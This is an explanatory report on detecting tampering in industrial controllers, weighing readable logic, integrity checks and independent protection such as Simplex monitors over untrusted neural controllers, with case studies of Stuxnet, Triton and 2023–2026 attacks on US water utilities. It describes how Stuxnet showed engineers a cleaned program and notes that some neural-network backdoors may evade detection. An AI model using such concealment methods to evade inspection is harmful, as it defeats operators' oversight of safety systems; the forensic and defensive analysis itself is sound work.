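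Industrial hardware makes regular checking harder. Instrumentation Tools' *#5 PLC Best Practices*, which reproduces one item from the list that Fluchs describes, warns that PLCs generally lack the processing power to compute fingerprints while running and that trying might crash them. The engineering software may be able to compute the fingerprints instead, and the plant can set an alarm for any change. But the check then depends on an engineering workstation, which an intruder may also control.

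The main objection is that a comparison is reliable only if the copy hasn't been altered, and an attacker who can reach the controller may also be able to reach the backups. For operational technology, NIST, the US standards agency, recommends keeping redundant backups on-site and off-site and protecting them with measures such as hashing, encryption and write-once media. A copy on write-once media in another building is hard to alter over a network, so operators who follow this advice have a good answer to this part of the objection.

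A second difficulty is that the signed model may not be the one that runs. People usually run large language models in compressed versions made by someone other than the original developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 popular repositories of these compressed models and found that none recorded enough information for an outsider to reproduce the files exactly. Industrial neural networks are far smaller, but a supplier may still convert one to fit it on a controller. An operator can fingerprint the converted file at acceptance and detect any later change to it, but the fingerprint won't show whether the supplier converted the model honestly.

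Integrity checks can't address the part of the objection about tampering before the first signature. CoSAI says that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance or robustness, and that producers must also test and document the model. Supporters can reply that such early tampering is rarer and more difficult, so a defence against the common kind is still worth having. That claim has to be tested against the incident record, but investigators are less likely to find tampering that nobody checks for.

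### Rely on independent protection

Supporters of independent protection assume that the attacker gets in. They argue that any controller, readable or not, may be subverted and any check may fail, so operators should decide which outcomes they can't tolerate and make them impossible by means the controller can't influence, such as a hard-wired trip, a separate measurement or an enforced limit on what the equipment will do.

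Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed a method on this basis called consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus 2025), an article published by the laboratory, describes how researchers there spent years finding and closing weaknesses in energy systems and concluded that they could never patch them all. They wanted a "physical backstop" that would prevent or lessen the effects of an attack. According to the preface to the laboratory's *Countering Cyber Sabotage*, modern networks are so complex that current defences cannot stop well-resourced attackers. Advocates of legibility make a similar complaint about neural networks, but the laboratory draws a different conclusion from it.

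The method starts from consequences. The guide to its first phase, *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020), tells the team to assume an attacker who already has access and credentials, understands the process and has plenty of resources. The team lists events that would cripple the organisation's essential services and scores each one on criteria such as safety, cost, the length of an outage and the area affected. Another criterion is confidence in the system's integrity, meaning whether the organisation could restore the system and trust it again. So even a method built around physical consequences has to account for the harm of not knowing what an attacker changed.

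In the last phase, the team looks for ways to eliminate the worst events. Freeman and a colleague give the example of a float switch that cuts power to a storage tank's pump, much like the safety switch at the waterworks, so that nobody can overfill the tank by cyber means alone. They call this a protection. Where a protection is impossible or undesirable, the team uses mitigations, which help the operator detect an attack, respond to it or recover.

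The float switch has no program to alter or interpret. It works the same way whether the PLC runs one line of structured text or a neural network, and whether tampering happened before or after acceptance. Neither legible logic nor an integrity check works the same way in all of these cases.

Oberhaus reports a successful trial with the utility Florida Power and Light, and more than 35 training and security projects with US utilities and defence sites. In one project, the team analysed thousands of miles of a gas company's pipelines and identified a handful of compressor stations and digital assets that needed better security. These figures show that operators find the method usable, but they don't measure how many attacks it has prevented, which would be very hard to know.

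A float switch can only cut the power. The Simplex design is for plants that need to keep running safely, and it allows for a controller that nobody fully trusts. Researchers developed it in the 1990s, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) says that its original purpose was to test complex new controllers and update running ones without danger. It has three parts:

- a complex controller, which performs well but comes with no guarantee of safety
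- a simple controller, which performs less well but which engineers have good reason to trust
- a monitor, which decides which of the two is in charge.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the usual arrangement, in which engineers certify the monitor and the simple controller in advance. The complex controller doesn't need to be certified. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the complex controller could be complex software, a neural network or even a human pilot.

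The tank shows how the monitor can work without any knowledge of the network. Suppose the designers want to keep the level from going above 95%. The pump can raise it by at most 2 percentage points a minute, the monitor checks it every 30 seconds, and the pump takes 30 seconds to stop. In the worst case, the level passes the takeover point just after a check. The tank then goes on filling for half a minute until the next check and for another half minute while the pump stops. The takeover point can therefore be no higher than

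95 − 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 93%

The monitor lets the network run the pump while the level is below 93%. At 93%, the simple controller takes over and stops the pump. The calculation uses none of the network's 65 weights, so its result is the same for a tampered network as for the original. The result does depend on the maximum filling rate and an accurate level reading, so supporters of this approach want the monitor to have its own sensor.

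*S3A* (2012) applies Simplex to deliberate attacks, using Stuxnet, malware that reprogrammed PLCs, as an example. It moves the monitor and the simple controller off the processor that runs the complex controller and onto separate hardware. It assumes that trusted engineers make all updates, and never remotely. An intruder who could update the monitor over the network could remove the protection.

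Later work has also relaxed the traditional rule that the simple controller stays in charge once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets a neural controller return to service and retrains it during operation so that it makes fewer unsafe choices. That suits a controller that makes mistakes, but after tampering an operator would probably want the neural controller to stay off until someone had examined it.

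*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that even the backup controller need not be verified in advance if checks are made during operation instead. In one case study, neural network controllers provably prevented collisions between simulated F-16 aircraft even though they sometimes gave unsafe commands. This is the hardest result for advocates of legibility to answer, because it shows that a system can be kept safe without anyone understanding its controllers. But someone still has to trust the checks and the model of the aircraft or plant they depend on.

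Independent protection has a serious gap, however, because it covers only the harms that someone foresaw and could put a limit on. A tampered network could switch the pump on and off so often that it wears out early, without the level reaching 93%. Tripping the equipment can also cause harm. Turning off a pump keeps its tank safe, but a town runs out of water if its pumps stay off. The protection may also be a programmable controller that an attacker can reach, as the safety system was in the Triton case.

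The method from Idaho offers partial answers. Teams rank events by severity because they know they can't protect against everything, and worn-out pumps matter less than a burst tank. Where a trip would do harm, a Simplex backup can keep the plant running at lower performance. Where a safety controller could be altered, a device like the float switch can do its job without a program. But none of this helps investigators establish what the tampered network did while it stayed within the limits, which is part of post-incident detectability. An operator could survive an attack without serious damage and still not know whether the network was safe to switch back on.

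### How the views combine and where they part

An operator can combine these approaches. At the waterworks, the neural network could run the pump below 93% and a readable rule could take over above that. Each time the network loads, the operator could check the fingerprint of its weights against a copy on write-once media. The operator could also keep the float switch at 95% in case everything else fails. CISA recommends elements of all three approaches. It tells operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, to plan how to bypass or replace an AI system, and to use alternative sensor readings as a check where AI actively updates control logic.

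Accepting this combination means accepting much of the narrowest legibility mandate, which covers only safety functions. The monitor and the backup rule have to be trustworthy, and the simplest way to make them so is to keep them short enough to read. Black-Box Simplex shows that there are other ways, but a waterworks has little reason to use one for a rule that fits on a single line. People still disagree about whether the network underneath should have to be legible too, and the answer depends largely on three questions of fact.

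**Do investigators detect tampering by reading the logic?** The case for a mandate depends on investigators learning a good deal from the program itself. If they usually discover tampering through a mismatch with a good copy, odd network traffic or strange equipment behavior, and need the logic only to fill in details, a mandate would add less than its supporters hope. Incidents in which no good copy survived would be especially informative, because investigators could still read a legible program but would have nothing to compare it with.

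If tools could reliably find a backdoor in a neural network or show what altered weights do, the main advantage of readable rules would shrink. Such tools could also catch tampering done before a controller is accepted, which integrity checks miss. Theorems show that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors cannot be found by any efficient test. It is unclear how far these results apply to small industrial networks, which are much easier to analyse than the largest models.

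**Does reading still work against a capable attacker?** A reader notices the 97% limit because it looks wrong. A more skilled attacker might make a change that looks like ordinary engineering, or interfere with the software that displays the program. If such attacks usually succeed, requiring legible controllers would mostly protect against less skilled attackers, and the case for spending the money on independent protection would be stronger. If most harmful changes instead leave something odd that a careful reader can find, legibility is worth paying for even in plants with good backups and trips.

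## What investigators found in Stuxnet and Triton

Stuxnet and Triton are publicly documented in enough detail to show how much investigators learn from reading a controller's program. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, reprogrammed Siemens PLCs at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Triton, also malware, reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Nobody discovered the tampering in either case by reading the logic. But investigators who had obtained Stuxnet's altered logic another way used it to work out the attack's purpose.

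### Stuxnet: failing centrifuges and crashing computers

The first reported symptom of Stuxnet was physical. In January 2010, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency noticed that centrifuges at Natanz, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, were failing at an unprecedented rate. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* that neither the inspectors nor, apparently, the technicians replacing the machines knew why. The plant removed about 1,000 centrifuges. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, a report from the Institute for Science and International Security, found the timing consistent with when an Iranian official said the country had suffered a cyber attack.

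Ordinary breakage was a plausible explanation for the centrifuge failures, because Iran had never managed to run this old design reliably. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the German control-system specialist Ralph Langner (2013) argues that the attackers meant to shorten the centrifuges' lives gradually to avoid damage that engineers could easily trace. He also cautions that the plant's troubles in 2009 could in theory have had another cause, since nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

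Five months after the inspectors' visit, the Belarusian security firm VirusBlokAda was troubleshooting computers in Iran that kept crashing and rebooting when it found the malware by chance on one of them. It reported the find on 17 June 2010. The US security company Symantec later found a sample from June 2009 in its archive, so this generation of Stuxnet had gone unrecognised for about a year.

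An older version had gone unrecognised for longer. Someone submitted it in 2007 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) describes its attack as closing valves in the enrichment plant. Specialists had access to the harmful controller logic for years but had no reason to look for it. Langner thinks they might never have found it without the later version, which was much easier to spot.

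When Stuxnet was found in 2010, early reports described it as espionage malware that stole design data from industrial systems. Langner recounts in *Stuxnet und die Folgen* (Langner Group, 2017) that he read one of these reports on 15 July, thought the malware made no sense as industrial espionage and put the matter aside.

On 6 August, seven weeks after the Belarusian announcement, Symantec reported that Stuxnet could place code on PLCs and hide it. Langner then looked at Stuxnet again. Symantec had also listed the software functions that Stuxnet intercepted. Langner saw that engineers' software needed many of them to load programs onto a controller, and that these were no use for reading or changing process values. Later that month, his team of three ran Stuxnet in a laboratory with a few Siemens PLCs as bait. It inspected the PLCs but did almost nothing to them. From what it looked for,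 Langner concluded that it was searching for a specific program at a specific plant. On 16 September he published part of the attack code and his hypothesis that the target was Iran's nuclear programme.

### The false view of the program

An engineer who suspected a controller at Natanz would normally have opened its program on the engineering workstation. An infected workstation would have displayed a readable program with nothing visibly wrong, while the PLC ran a different one. Symantec's *Exploring Stuxnet's PLC Infection Process*, published in September 2010, explains that the hiding took place on the Windows computer and not in the PLC. Stuxnet had taken over the software that passes requests between the two. When an engineer asked for a part of the program that Stuxnet had altered, the workstation displayed a cleaned version. It also left Stuxnet's own additions out of the list of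 program parts.

An integrity check run from the same workstation would probably have missed the tampering too, because it would have compared the known-good copy with the version Stuxnet had cleaned and found a match. Defenders needed a connection to the PLC that bypassed the infected computer, both to read the code and to compare it with the known-good copy.

Investigators disagreed at first about whether a clean workstation would have been enough to detect Stuxnet on a PLC. Langner wrote in an email of 27 August 2010 that it would not, because Stuxnet had changed system functions that the engineering software doesn't inspect. He thought that only the network traffic would show what the PLC had received. The February 2011 version of Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* contradicts this, reporting that an engineer with a clean computer could recognise an infected PLC by examining two standard parts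 of its program. Symantec had several more months for its analysis, and Langner's own 2013 report includes a picture of the altered program open in the engineering software. His email therefore looks like an interim view that turned out to be wrong.

An engineer at Natanz with a clean laptop and a good memory of the original program could probably have seen that it had changed. No public evidence suggests that anyone tried. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told Langner that the team did no testing of its own in 2010.

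The operators' displays were also misleading, but the two investigations differ on how. Symantec found that Stuxnet recorded normal motor speeds and played them back to the monitoring system during the sabotage. Langner calls this a common misconception. In his account, the attack on motor speeds suspended the plant's own program, so the speeds stored in the PLC stopped updating and any display would have kept showing the last normal values. He found playback only in the separate attack on valves and pressure, which repeated a 21-second recording in a loop. On either account, an operator watching the motor speeds would have seen nothing unusual.

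Evidence from outside these displays was harder to fake. Langner points out that staff who took off their ear protection could have heard the machines slow from 63,000 revolutions a minute almost to a stop and then speed up again. He also thinks anyone who had thoroughly analysed the traffic between the monitoring computers and the PLCs would have realised within hours that something was wrong.

### Working out what the altered logic was for

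Langner's team recovered the altered logic without a controller from Natanz, because the malware had to contain that logic in order to install it. The team decrypted the logic and ran it through a decompiler, a program that turned the machine code into a readable list of low-level PLC instructions. The team then rewrote these instructions by hand in a clearer form, which took hours or days for each function. The recovered code had no comments or variable names, so the analysts added their own as they worked out what each part did.

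Symantec had also extracted all the controller code by the end of September 2010, but still didn't know what it was meant to control. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010), the post announcing Symantec's findings, explained that an instruction sets an address to a number, but whether that address belongs to a pump, a centrifuge or a conveyor belt "cannot be seen from the code". Symantec asked for help from people who had programmed large plants in several industries.

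A Dutch expert in Profibus, a network that connects controllers to equipment, replied with some tips. By November, Symantec's *Stuxnet Breakthrough* had identified the equipment as frequency converters, power supplies that set the speed of a motor. The code required converters from a manufacturer in Finland or one in Iran, operating between 807 and 1,210 hertz. Few industrial processes run motors that fast. The United States controls exports of efficient converters that go above 600 hertz because they can be used to enrich uranium. Stuxnet changed the motors' speed for short periods over several months, which now made sense as sabotage.

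In the Institute for Science and International Security's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, nuclear analysts still wanted more confirmation of the target but accepted that Symantec had a legitimate case that Stuxnet could disrupt or destroy Iranian-type centrifuges.

Langner found some of that confirmation just before Christmas 2010, when he learned that each cascade at Natanz, a group of linked centrifuges, had 164 machines. He already knew that number from many places in the code. The code also contained a table with 15 groups, which matched fairly well with the physicist Alexander Glaser's calculation of how Iran probably divided a cascade into 15 stages. In December 2011, Langner studied a 2008 press photograph of President Ahmadinejad in the Natanz control room. He realised that the dots on a screen stood for individual centrifuges and that small marks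 below them divided the stages. When he counted the dots, they matched the code exactly.

Investigators took about five months from the Belarusian announcement to establish that the code sabotaged motors, and almost 18 months to match it exactly to the plant. The findings are fairly reliable because two groups worked on the same material. Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet analysis and Symantec's dossier update* (2011) reports that Symantec verified many of Langner's results on the valve attack, including the fake sensor readings.

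That attack also shows a limit of readable instructions. In February 2011, Symantec could describe the attack's stages and how many centrifuges it would affect, but not what it would do to them, because the samples lacked the block of data containing the values it would send. Langner had a related difficulty because much of the code only pointed from one area of data to another. He made progress by matching the data to the layout of the plant. The tank network poses the same problem.

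### Triton: one shutdown, then six

The Triton case involved Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, at the Petro Rabigh complex in Saudi Arabia. According to Miller's *The Opportunity In The Crisis*, which draws on press reports and statements from those involved, one of the controllers shut down in June 2017. The plant asked Schneider for help, and the company collected logs and diagnostic data, checked the controller's mechanics, studied the data in its own laboratory and dealt with what it took to be a mechanical fault.

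Two months later, in August, six controllers shut down. This made the plant's engineers suspicious, and a search then turned up malware written to resemble legitimate Schneider logic. An error in the malware had caused the shutdown. Miller suggests that the company might have been fooled again if only one controller had shut down.

Responders then found many other traces of an intrusion:

- antivirus alerts about a tool for stealing passwords
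- remote-control sessions on the engineering workstation, coming from inside the network
- scripts on that workstation, created at around the time of the August attack
- unknown programs in the memory of the infected controllers.

So the usual account of the case holds up. People took the June shutdown for a fault and recognised the tampering only after August. It is still disputed whether they could have recognised it in June. Gutmanis, the main responder, thinks Schneider could have. Schneider replied that the plant's engineers hadn't suspected a security incident. They had taken the controller offline, removed its main processors and sent them to a Schneider laboratory in California. Removing the power cleared the memory, and after that, Schneider said, nobody could have concluded from the processors that a cyber attack was the cause.

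Schneider's explanation is convincing about the processors, but the plant could still have examined its workstation and its network, where the intruders still had access. The laboratory tested only whether the controller performed its safety function correctly, and found that it did. A controller can pass that test after the only copy of the malicious program has been lost from its memory.

Responders later concluded that the same malware caused the June shutdown. The processors' memory was gone, so they presumably relied on other traces, which makes this conclusion less certain than the finding for August.

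Gutmanis believes that the attackers had grown complacent after nearly two years in the network. They left tools behind and then tried to remove them. The plant had made their work easier. The security company Dragos found that a physical switch on the safety controller was set to allow programming, and that the safety system was connected to the operations network against recommended practice. The older version of Stuxnet also attacked a protection system, the controllers that kept centrifuge pressure within limits.

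### Which evidence answered each question

The following table applies the five investigative questions to both cases. Each answer begins with the kind of evidence that contributed most.

| Question | Stuxnet | Triton |
|---|---|---|
| Did the controller change? | **Chance.** Crashing computers led researchers to the malware, and the malware contained the altered logic. | **Physical symptom.** Six shutdowns prompted a search, and responders found programs in memory that did not belong there. |
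| Was the change malicious? | **Readable logic**, together with laboratory tests of the malware. | **Traces on computers**, such as the intruders' tools and remote sessions. |
| What did it do? | **Readable logic**, once investigators combined it with knowledge of the plant. | **Physical symptom.** It shut down the controllers by mistake. The intended effect is less clear. |
| When was it made, and by whom? | **Traces on computers.** Timestamps in the malware dated infections from June 2009. The logic did not identify its authors. | **Traces on computers.** File dates pointed to August, and other evidence to a much earlier break-in. |
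| What could the operator safely restore? | **A known-good copy**, loaded from a clean computer. | **No clear public answer.** The June repair left the intruders in the network. |

Other kinds of evidence helped show who was behind both attacks. In June 2012, David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported that officials he interviewed had described Stuxnet as part of a secret US operation. For Triton, the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute in October 2020, and the Justice Department unsealed charges against one of the institute's employees in March 2022.

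An integrity check did not reveal the change in either case. This is weak evidence against such checks, because neither plant is known to have run one through a channel the attackers didn't control. Langner argues that advanced attacks of this kind always involve unauthorised configuration changes, and that an operator who can detect and prevent those changes is effectively protected. His company sells software for this purpose, but both cases did involve unauthorised changes. His claim about protection is too strong unless the check can also detect changes hidden by a false view like the one in Stuxnet.

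The cases give more qualified support to a legibility mandate. Readable logic was the best evidence of Stuxnet's purpose, and investigators would have found it much harder to connect an opaque program with 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. But a mandate binds controller suppliers, not the attackers who wrote the code that investigators had to understand. That code had no names or comments, and experts took months to interpret it. At Natanz, a mandate could have ensured that the original program was clear. An engineer with a true copy of the running program could then have compared the two line by line.

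Getting that true copy was the harder problem in both cases, since Stuxnet falsified it and the June repair at Petro Rabigh erased it. One possible source is recorded network traffic. Qasim, Smith and Ahmed (2020), in *Control Logic Forensics Framework using Built-in Decompiler of Engineering Software*, built a tool that uses a recording of a program being sent to a PLC to imitate that PLC. The manufacturer's engineering software then reads the program back from the tool and displays it as source code. The tool recovered programs from recordings of 40 transfers to one model of Schneider PLC, which was not a Triconex safety controller. It doesn't depend on the suspect PLC's memory, and an investigator can run it with a clean copy of the engineering software. But the plant must have been recording its traffic when the program was changed, possibly months before anyone suspected a change.

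## What the attacks on water and energy controllers from 2023 to 2026 showed

In the summer of 2026, at least one American organisation found altered PLC programs after noticing discrepancies in its ladder logic. Nobody discovered Stuxnet or Triton this way. The organisation was one of many victims of attacks on PLCs that their owners had left reachable from the internet. These attacks took far less skill than Stuxnet or Triton and were much more common, so they are a better guide to what an ordinary utility is likely to face.

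The fullest public account is the advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (AA26-097A), which the FBI, CISA and other US agencies published on 7 April 2026 and updated on 22 July. The agencies attribute the campaign to a group affiliated with Iran and think it probably escalated in response to the hostilities between Iran, the United States and Israel.

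### The Unitronics attacks of 2023

An earlier campaign began in November 2023, when attackers calling themselves CyberAv3ngers started breaking into PLCs made by the Israeli company Unitronics and used by many waterworks. US agencies link the group to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The attackers compromised at least 75 devices. According to an earlier FBI advisory, they left an image on the devices that began "You have been hacked".

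Nobody needed forensic skills to notice that. The attackers also made a crude change to the program, replacing the valid ladder logic with their own. An engineer who opened it would see at once that it wasn't the plant's, and any integrity check against a good copy would reveal the mismatch.

Yet in July 2026, more than two and a half years later, the agencies wrote that the malicious code "continues to be observed". They may mean that attackers kept using it on new devices, or that some owners never restored the ones already attacked. In the second case, even an obvious attack did not lead every owner to repair the program.

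### Ordinary logic with the safe limits overridden

The April version of the 2026 advisory described a less conspicuous campaign. The FBI reported that since at least March the group had disrupted PLCs in waterworks, energy companies and local government. It had extracted project files and altered the data on operators' displays. Some victims lost money or had to interrupt operations. The April version did not describe any changes to the control logic.

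The July update reported that the attackers had modified and deleted logic in project files. Some changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without any warning to the operators. The group was still active in July, so it is unclear whether the attackers made the changes after April or investigators needed three more months to find them.

The most informative case is that of one US victim, whose project file the FBI describes. The file still contained the ladder logic that ran the equipment, but the attackers had added logic that overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits.

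The equivalent in the tank program would be to leave the line with the 90% limit untouched and overrule it elsewhere in the program. An engineer who looked up the limit would find the correct number and might stop there. To find the problem, the engineer would have to think to examine everything that affects the pump's output, although engineering software can list the relevant rungs.

Such a change would also be hard to notice from the plant's behaviour. If the ordinary logic still works, the pump starts and stops as usual until the level reaches the limit. Readable logic has an advantage here over physical symptoms, which revealed Triton only after it had shut down the plant's safety controllers.

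The added logic is also fairly good evidence of malice. A limit changed from 90% to 91% could be a careless edit, but an instruction that cancels a safety limit has few innocent explanations. Engineers sometimes bypass a limit during maintenance, so investigators would still want to check the record of authorised work.

The models the advisory names are general-purpose PLCs, so the attackers were probably overriding safety logic inside ordinary controllers, not attacking separate safety systems as in Triton. A float switch with no program would have worked despite such tampering. Drafters of the narrowest kind of legibility mandate, which is limited to safety functions, would have to decide whether it covers a shutdown rule in the same PLC as the everyday control program.

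Some of the changes were in reusable code modules, which Rockwell Automation, the manufacturer of many of the targeted PLCs, calls Add-On Instructions. An engineer writes a module once, for example to start a pump safely, and the main program can then use it for each pump. This makes programs shorter and easier to read, because a reader who trusts the module doesn't have to study it each time. But if someone alters the module, every pump that uses it may behave differently while the main program looks the same, so a reviewer has to open the modules too.

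### What the agencies tell defenders to do

The July update tells operators to review the project files running on their PLCs for unauthorised changes. This is the clearest official advice to use legible logic to detect tampering. The following table lists each part of the advice and what it would require if the controller were a neural network.

| Advice | Does it need a known-good copy? | Would it work on a neural controller? |
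|---|---|---|
| Use the manufacturer's integrity-checking tools | Yes, or a trusted fingerprint of one | Yes, if the tools cover the file of weights |
| Visually compare the running program with known-good logic | Yes | Barely. An engineer would see that numbers differ but not what the difference does |
| Make sure that reusable logic and input/output settings are valid | It helps, but design documents and wiring diagrams may be enough | For the settings, yes. For the learned behaviour, only through testing or verification |
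| Check that a backup contains no malicious logic before restoring it | Not if an engineer can read the backup and judge it | Only with an older trusted copy, or through testing or verification |

The advice to compare programs by eye probably exists because software, though faster and more accurate than people at comparing files, reports every difference, including legitimate ones. A PLC program that has been in service for five years may differ from the saved copy because an engineer adjusted a timer or replaced a sensor and never updated the file. A person then has to decide which changes are legitimate, and legibility helps with that decision.

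The comparison is reliable only if the workstation shows the program that is actually running. An infected workstation can show a false one, as Stuxnet demonstrated. The agencies partly address this risk by telling operators to review the logs and settings of connected workstations, displays and modems, and to reinstall the software on any device the attackers seem to have reached. They don't tell operators to do this before comparing the programs, although that would be safer.

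Legible logic can help an operator check whether a backup already contains tampering. A matching fingerprint would show only that the backup hadn't changed since the operator stored it. The backup has to predate the tampering, and the operator may not know when the tampering happened. The advisory lists internet addresses that the group was already using in January 2025, 15 months before the agencies published their warning. That doesn't prove that anyone altered a PLC that early, but a victim would be unwise to trust a backup just because it dates from 2025.

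But an engineer can read the backup and check each shutdown rule against the plant's design, though a small change to a setting might escape notice. If the controller were a neural network, the operator would need an older set of weights, a supplier who could vouch for a set of weights, or a tool that finds unwanted behaviour in the network.

The agencies also recommend setting the physical switch on a PLC to "run", which prevents anyone from changing the program remotely. The plant attacked with Triton had left the equivalent switch in the programming position. According to the July update, switching to "run" also locks in whatever program is loaded. An operator who turns the switch before checking the program may therefore protect the attackers' version. The switch would protect weights as well as ladder logic, provided the weights are stored in the part of the controller that it locks.

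### The lock-outs of July 2026

Four days after the update, a much less subtle wave of attacks began. The Hacker News (2026) reports that attackers targeted operational technology at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July. In Braham, the water plant went offline and residents had to use as little water as possible until treatment resumed. Plymouth lost cellular communication with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, and its staff ran them manually. South St. Paul and Maple Plain kept services running after the attack affected automated controls.

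Minnesota IT Services, the state's technology agency, was coordinating information about the attacks by 28 July. Two days later, the agency said that no Minnesota community was still asking residents to change how they used water, according to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice issued with the US Environmental Protection Agency on 30 July, cites reports from utilities in at least seven states. Attackers had changed the PLCs' network addresses and set new passwords, so utilities could no longer monitor or control the equipment. Some lost water pressure and others had flooding. In an alert the same day, CISA (2026) added that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual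 operation.

Operators can tell they have been locked out without reading the controller's logic, and an engineer who can't log in to a PLC probably can't open its program anyway. A legibility mandate would not have helped with these lockouts, since the programs were presumably readable already.

The lock-outs could also have hidden changes to the logic. *NO EXPLOIT REQUIRED*, an analysis by the pseudonymous blogger cyberwarrior76, raises this possibility. A PLC keeps running its program when it loses its network connection, so changing its address and password should lock operators out without stopping the pumps. Yet some utilities lost pressure. The post offers three explanations: someone stopped the program, someone altered it, or the plant's design made the pumps depend on a network connection. Cyberwarrior76 thinks a stopped program fits the official advice best, but all three are inferences,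 and no public document confirms any of them for a particular utility. If some programs were altered, a utility that only restored its passwords and connections may still be running the attackers' logic.

Restoring access can also destroy evidence of tampering. According to cyberwarrior76, the manufacturer's procedure for one common model clears the controller's memory before the owner reloads the program. Consistent with this, CISA tells operators to make sure they have a clean backup in case they are locked out. A small utility will reasonably put water service first, but if it clears the memory without saving a copy, nobody can later establish whether the logic had changed. Engineers at Petro Rabigh also lost such evidence when they removed the safety controller's processors after the June shutdown.

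It is uncertain who carried out the July attacks. Several US officials said that intelligence agencies considered Iran the likely culprit (*U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). At about the same time, Stengle and Tucker (2026) of the Associated Press reported that Minnesota officials had not identified anyone. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive later reported that a group called APT Iran had claimed credit.

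Cyberwarrior76 argues that the lock-outs and the campaign in AA26-097A were separate, partly because they involved different families of Rockwell controllers. That reason weakened in September, when Rockwell Automation (2026) revised its notice about the lock-outs to list four targeted series, including the Micro850, which also appears in AA26-097A. The overlap is still poor evidence of a common attacker, since anyone can look for exposed PLCs of a popular make.

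### How people noticed

Maple Plain identified its incident within hours. The City of Maple Plain (2026) said in a 27 July press release that it had discovered the problem early that morning and that staff had kept water and wastewater services running normally.

WSB-TV, a local television station, first reported the event in Clayton County, Georgia, as a pump station failure at about 1 a.m. on 27 July that left some customers with low pressure or no water until about 4 a.m. The water authority told residents to boil their water and lifted the advice the next day. WABE's *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies* reports that the authority waited until the following Monday, a week after the failure, to announce that "unauthorized cyber activity" might have caused or contributed to it. By then the attacks in other states were national news. Without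 those attacks, the authority might well have treated the event as an ordinary breakdown.

A day after that announcement, Columbus Water Works, also in Georgia, disclosed a breach that had not affected its service, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Cyberwarrior76 writes that the utility learned of the breach from a federal agency. If so, staff had not detected the intrusion from the plant's behaviour or its logic.

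In the case most relevant to a legibility mandate, at least one organisation reported modified project files "after noticing ladder logic discrepancies across several sites". The FBI's July notice gives the case only one sentence, which doesn't say whether a person or a program found the discrepancies, or what prompted the organisation to look. The organisation may already have been suspicious because of the lock-outs elsewhere.

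The sentence could mean that engineers compared each site with its saved program, or that they compared the sites with one another. Comparing sites would give a utility a partial substitute for a known-good copy. Suppose a utility has ten pumping stations that run the same program apart from settings such as the height of each tank. All ten programs have different fingerprints, so comparing fingerprints can't show which program to suspect. But an engineer who reads the programs can see that nine differ only in their settings and the tenth has an extra rung.

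This would only sometimes work with ten neural controllers. If every station used the same file of weights, the engineer could find the altered one by comparing the files' fingerprints, without reading the weights. If the supplier had trained each network on its own station's data, all the weights would differ and the engineer would have no easy way to find the altered one. In either case, the method fails if the attackers make the same change at every station.

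The FBI also observed that several victims had similar network setups because outside contractors had installed them, which may have let attackers repeat a successful attack on a contractor's other customers. This similarity could also help defenders, because a contractor that has installed nearly identical programs at 40 small utilities is better placed than any one of those utilities to notice that a program has changed.

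Many utilities lack records showing when a change happened and who made it. The agencies tell operators to turn on logging in the cellular modems that connect remote sites and to review the logs regularly. But CISA warns that even utilities with mature security may have modems that suppliers or contractors installed and that appear in no inventory. A utility wouldn't know to collect logs from those modems. A readable program might still show an investigator what a change did, but the investigator could have little other evidence.

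### Traffic that looks like ordinary engineering

On 30 November 2026, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a longer history of the group behind the Unitronics attacks, written in partnership with Siemens. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) traces the group's shift from defacing operators' displays to manipulating safety controls. The targets were water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. Geller (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, interprets the findings as a sign that the group is becoming bolder and more destructive.

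IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) reports that the group spent 18 months building and rotating a fleet of rented servers running commercial engineering software. It probably connected to PLCs with the same kind of software that plant engineers use, and needed no custom malware.

The Stuxnet and Triton attacks left malware that investigators could analyse, and the Stuxnet malware contained the altered logic. An attacker who uses ordinary engineering software may leave no malicious file, and the network traffic could resemble authorised work except in its source and timing. The altered program in the PLC may then be the best evidence left, which makes it more important that someone can read it.

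Other evidence is still useful. An operator who knows that only two laptops should connect to a PLC can treat any other connection as suspicious, whatever software made it. IntelFusions also reports that the group's servers shared an identifying feature, which defenders can look for in their records. Neither method requires a legible controller, and both can give a warning before anyone changes the logic.

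The Unit 42 research is weaker as a second source on how the attackers changed the logic because, as IntelFusions notes, the researchers cited CISA when they described rewritten control and safety logic and degraded alarms. So the public evidence for those changes still comes largely from the US agencies, which have not published the altered programs or named the victims.

### The tampering nobody found

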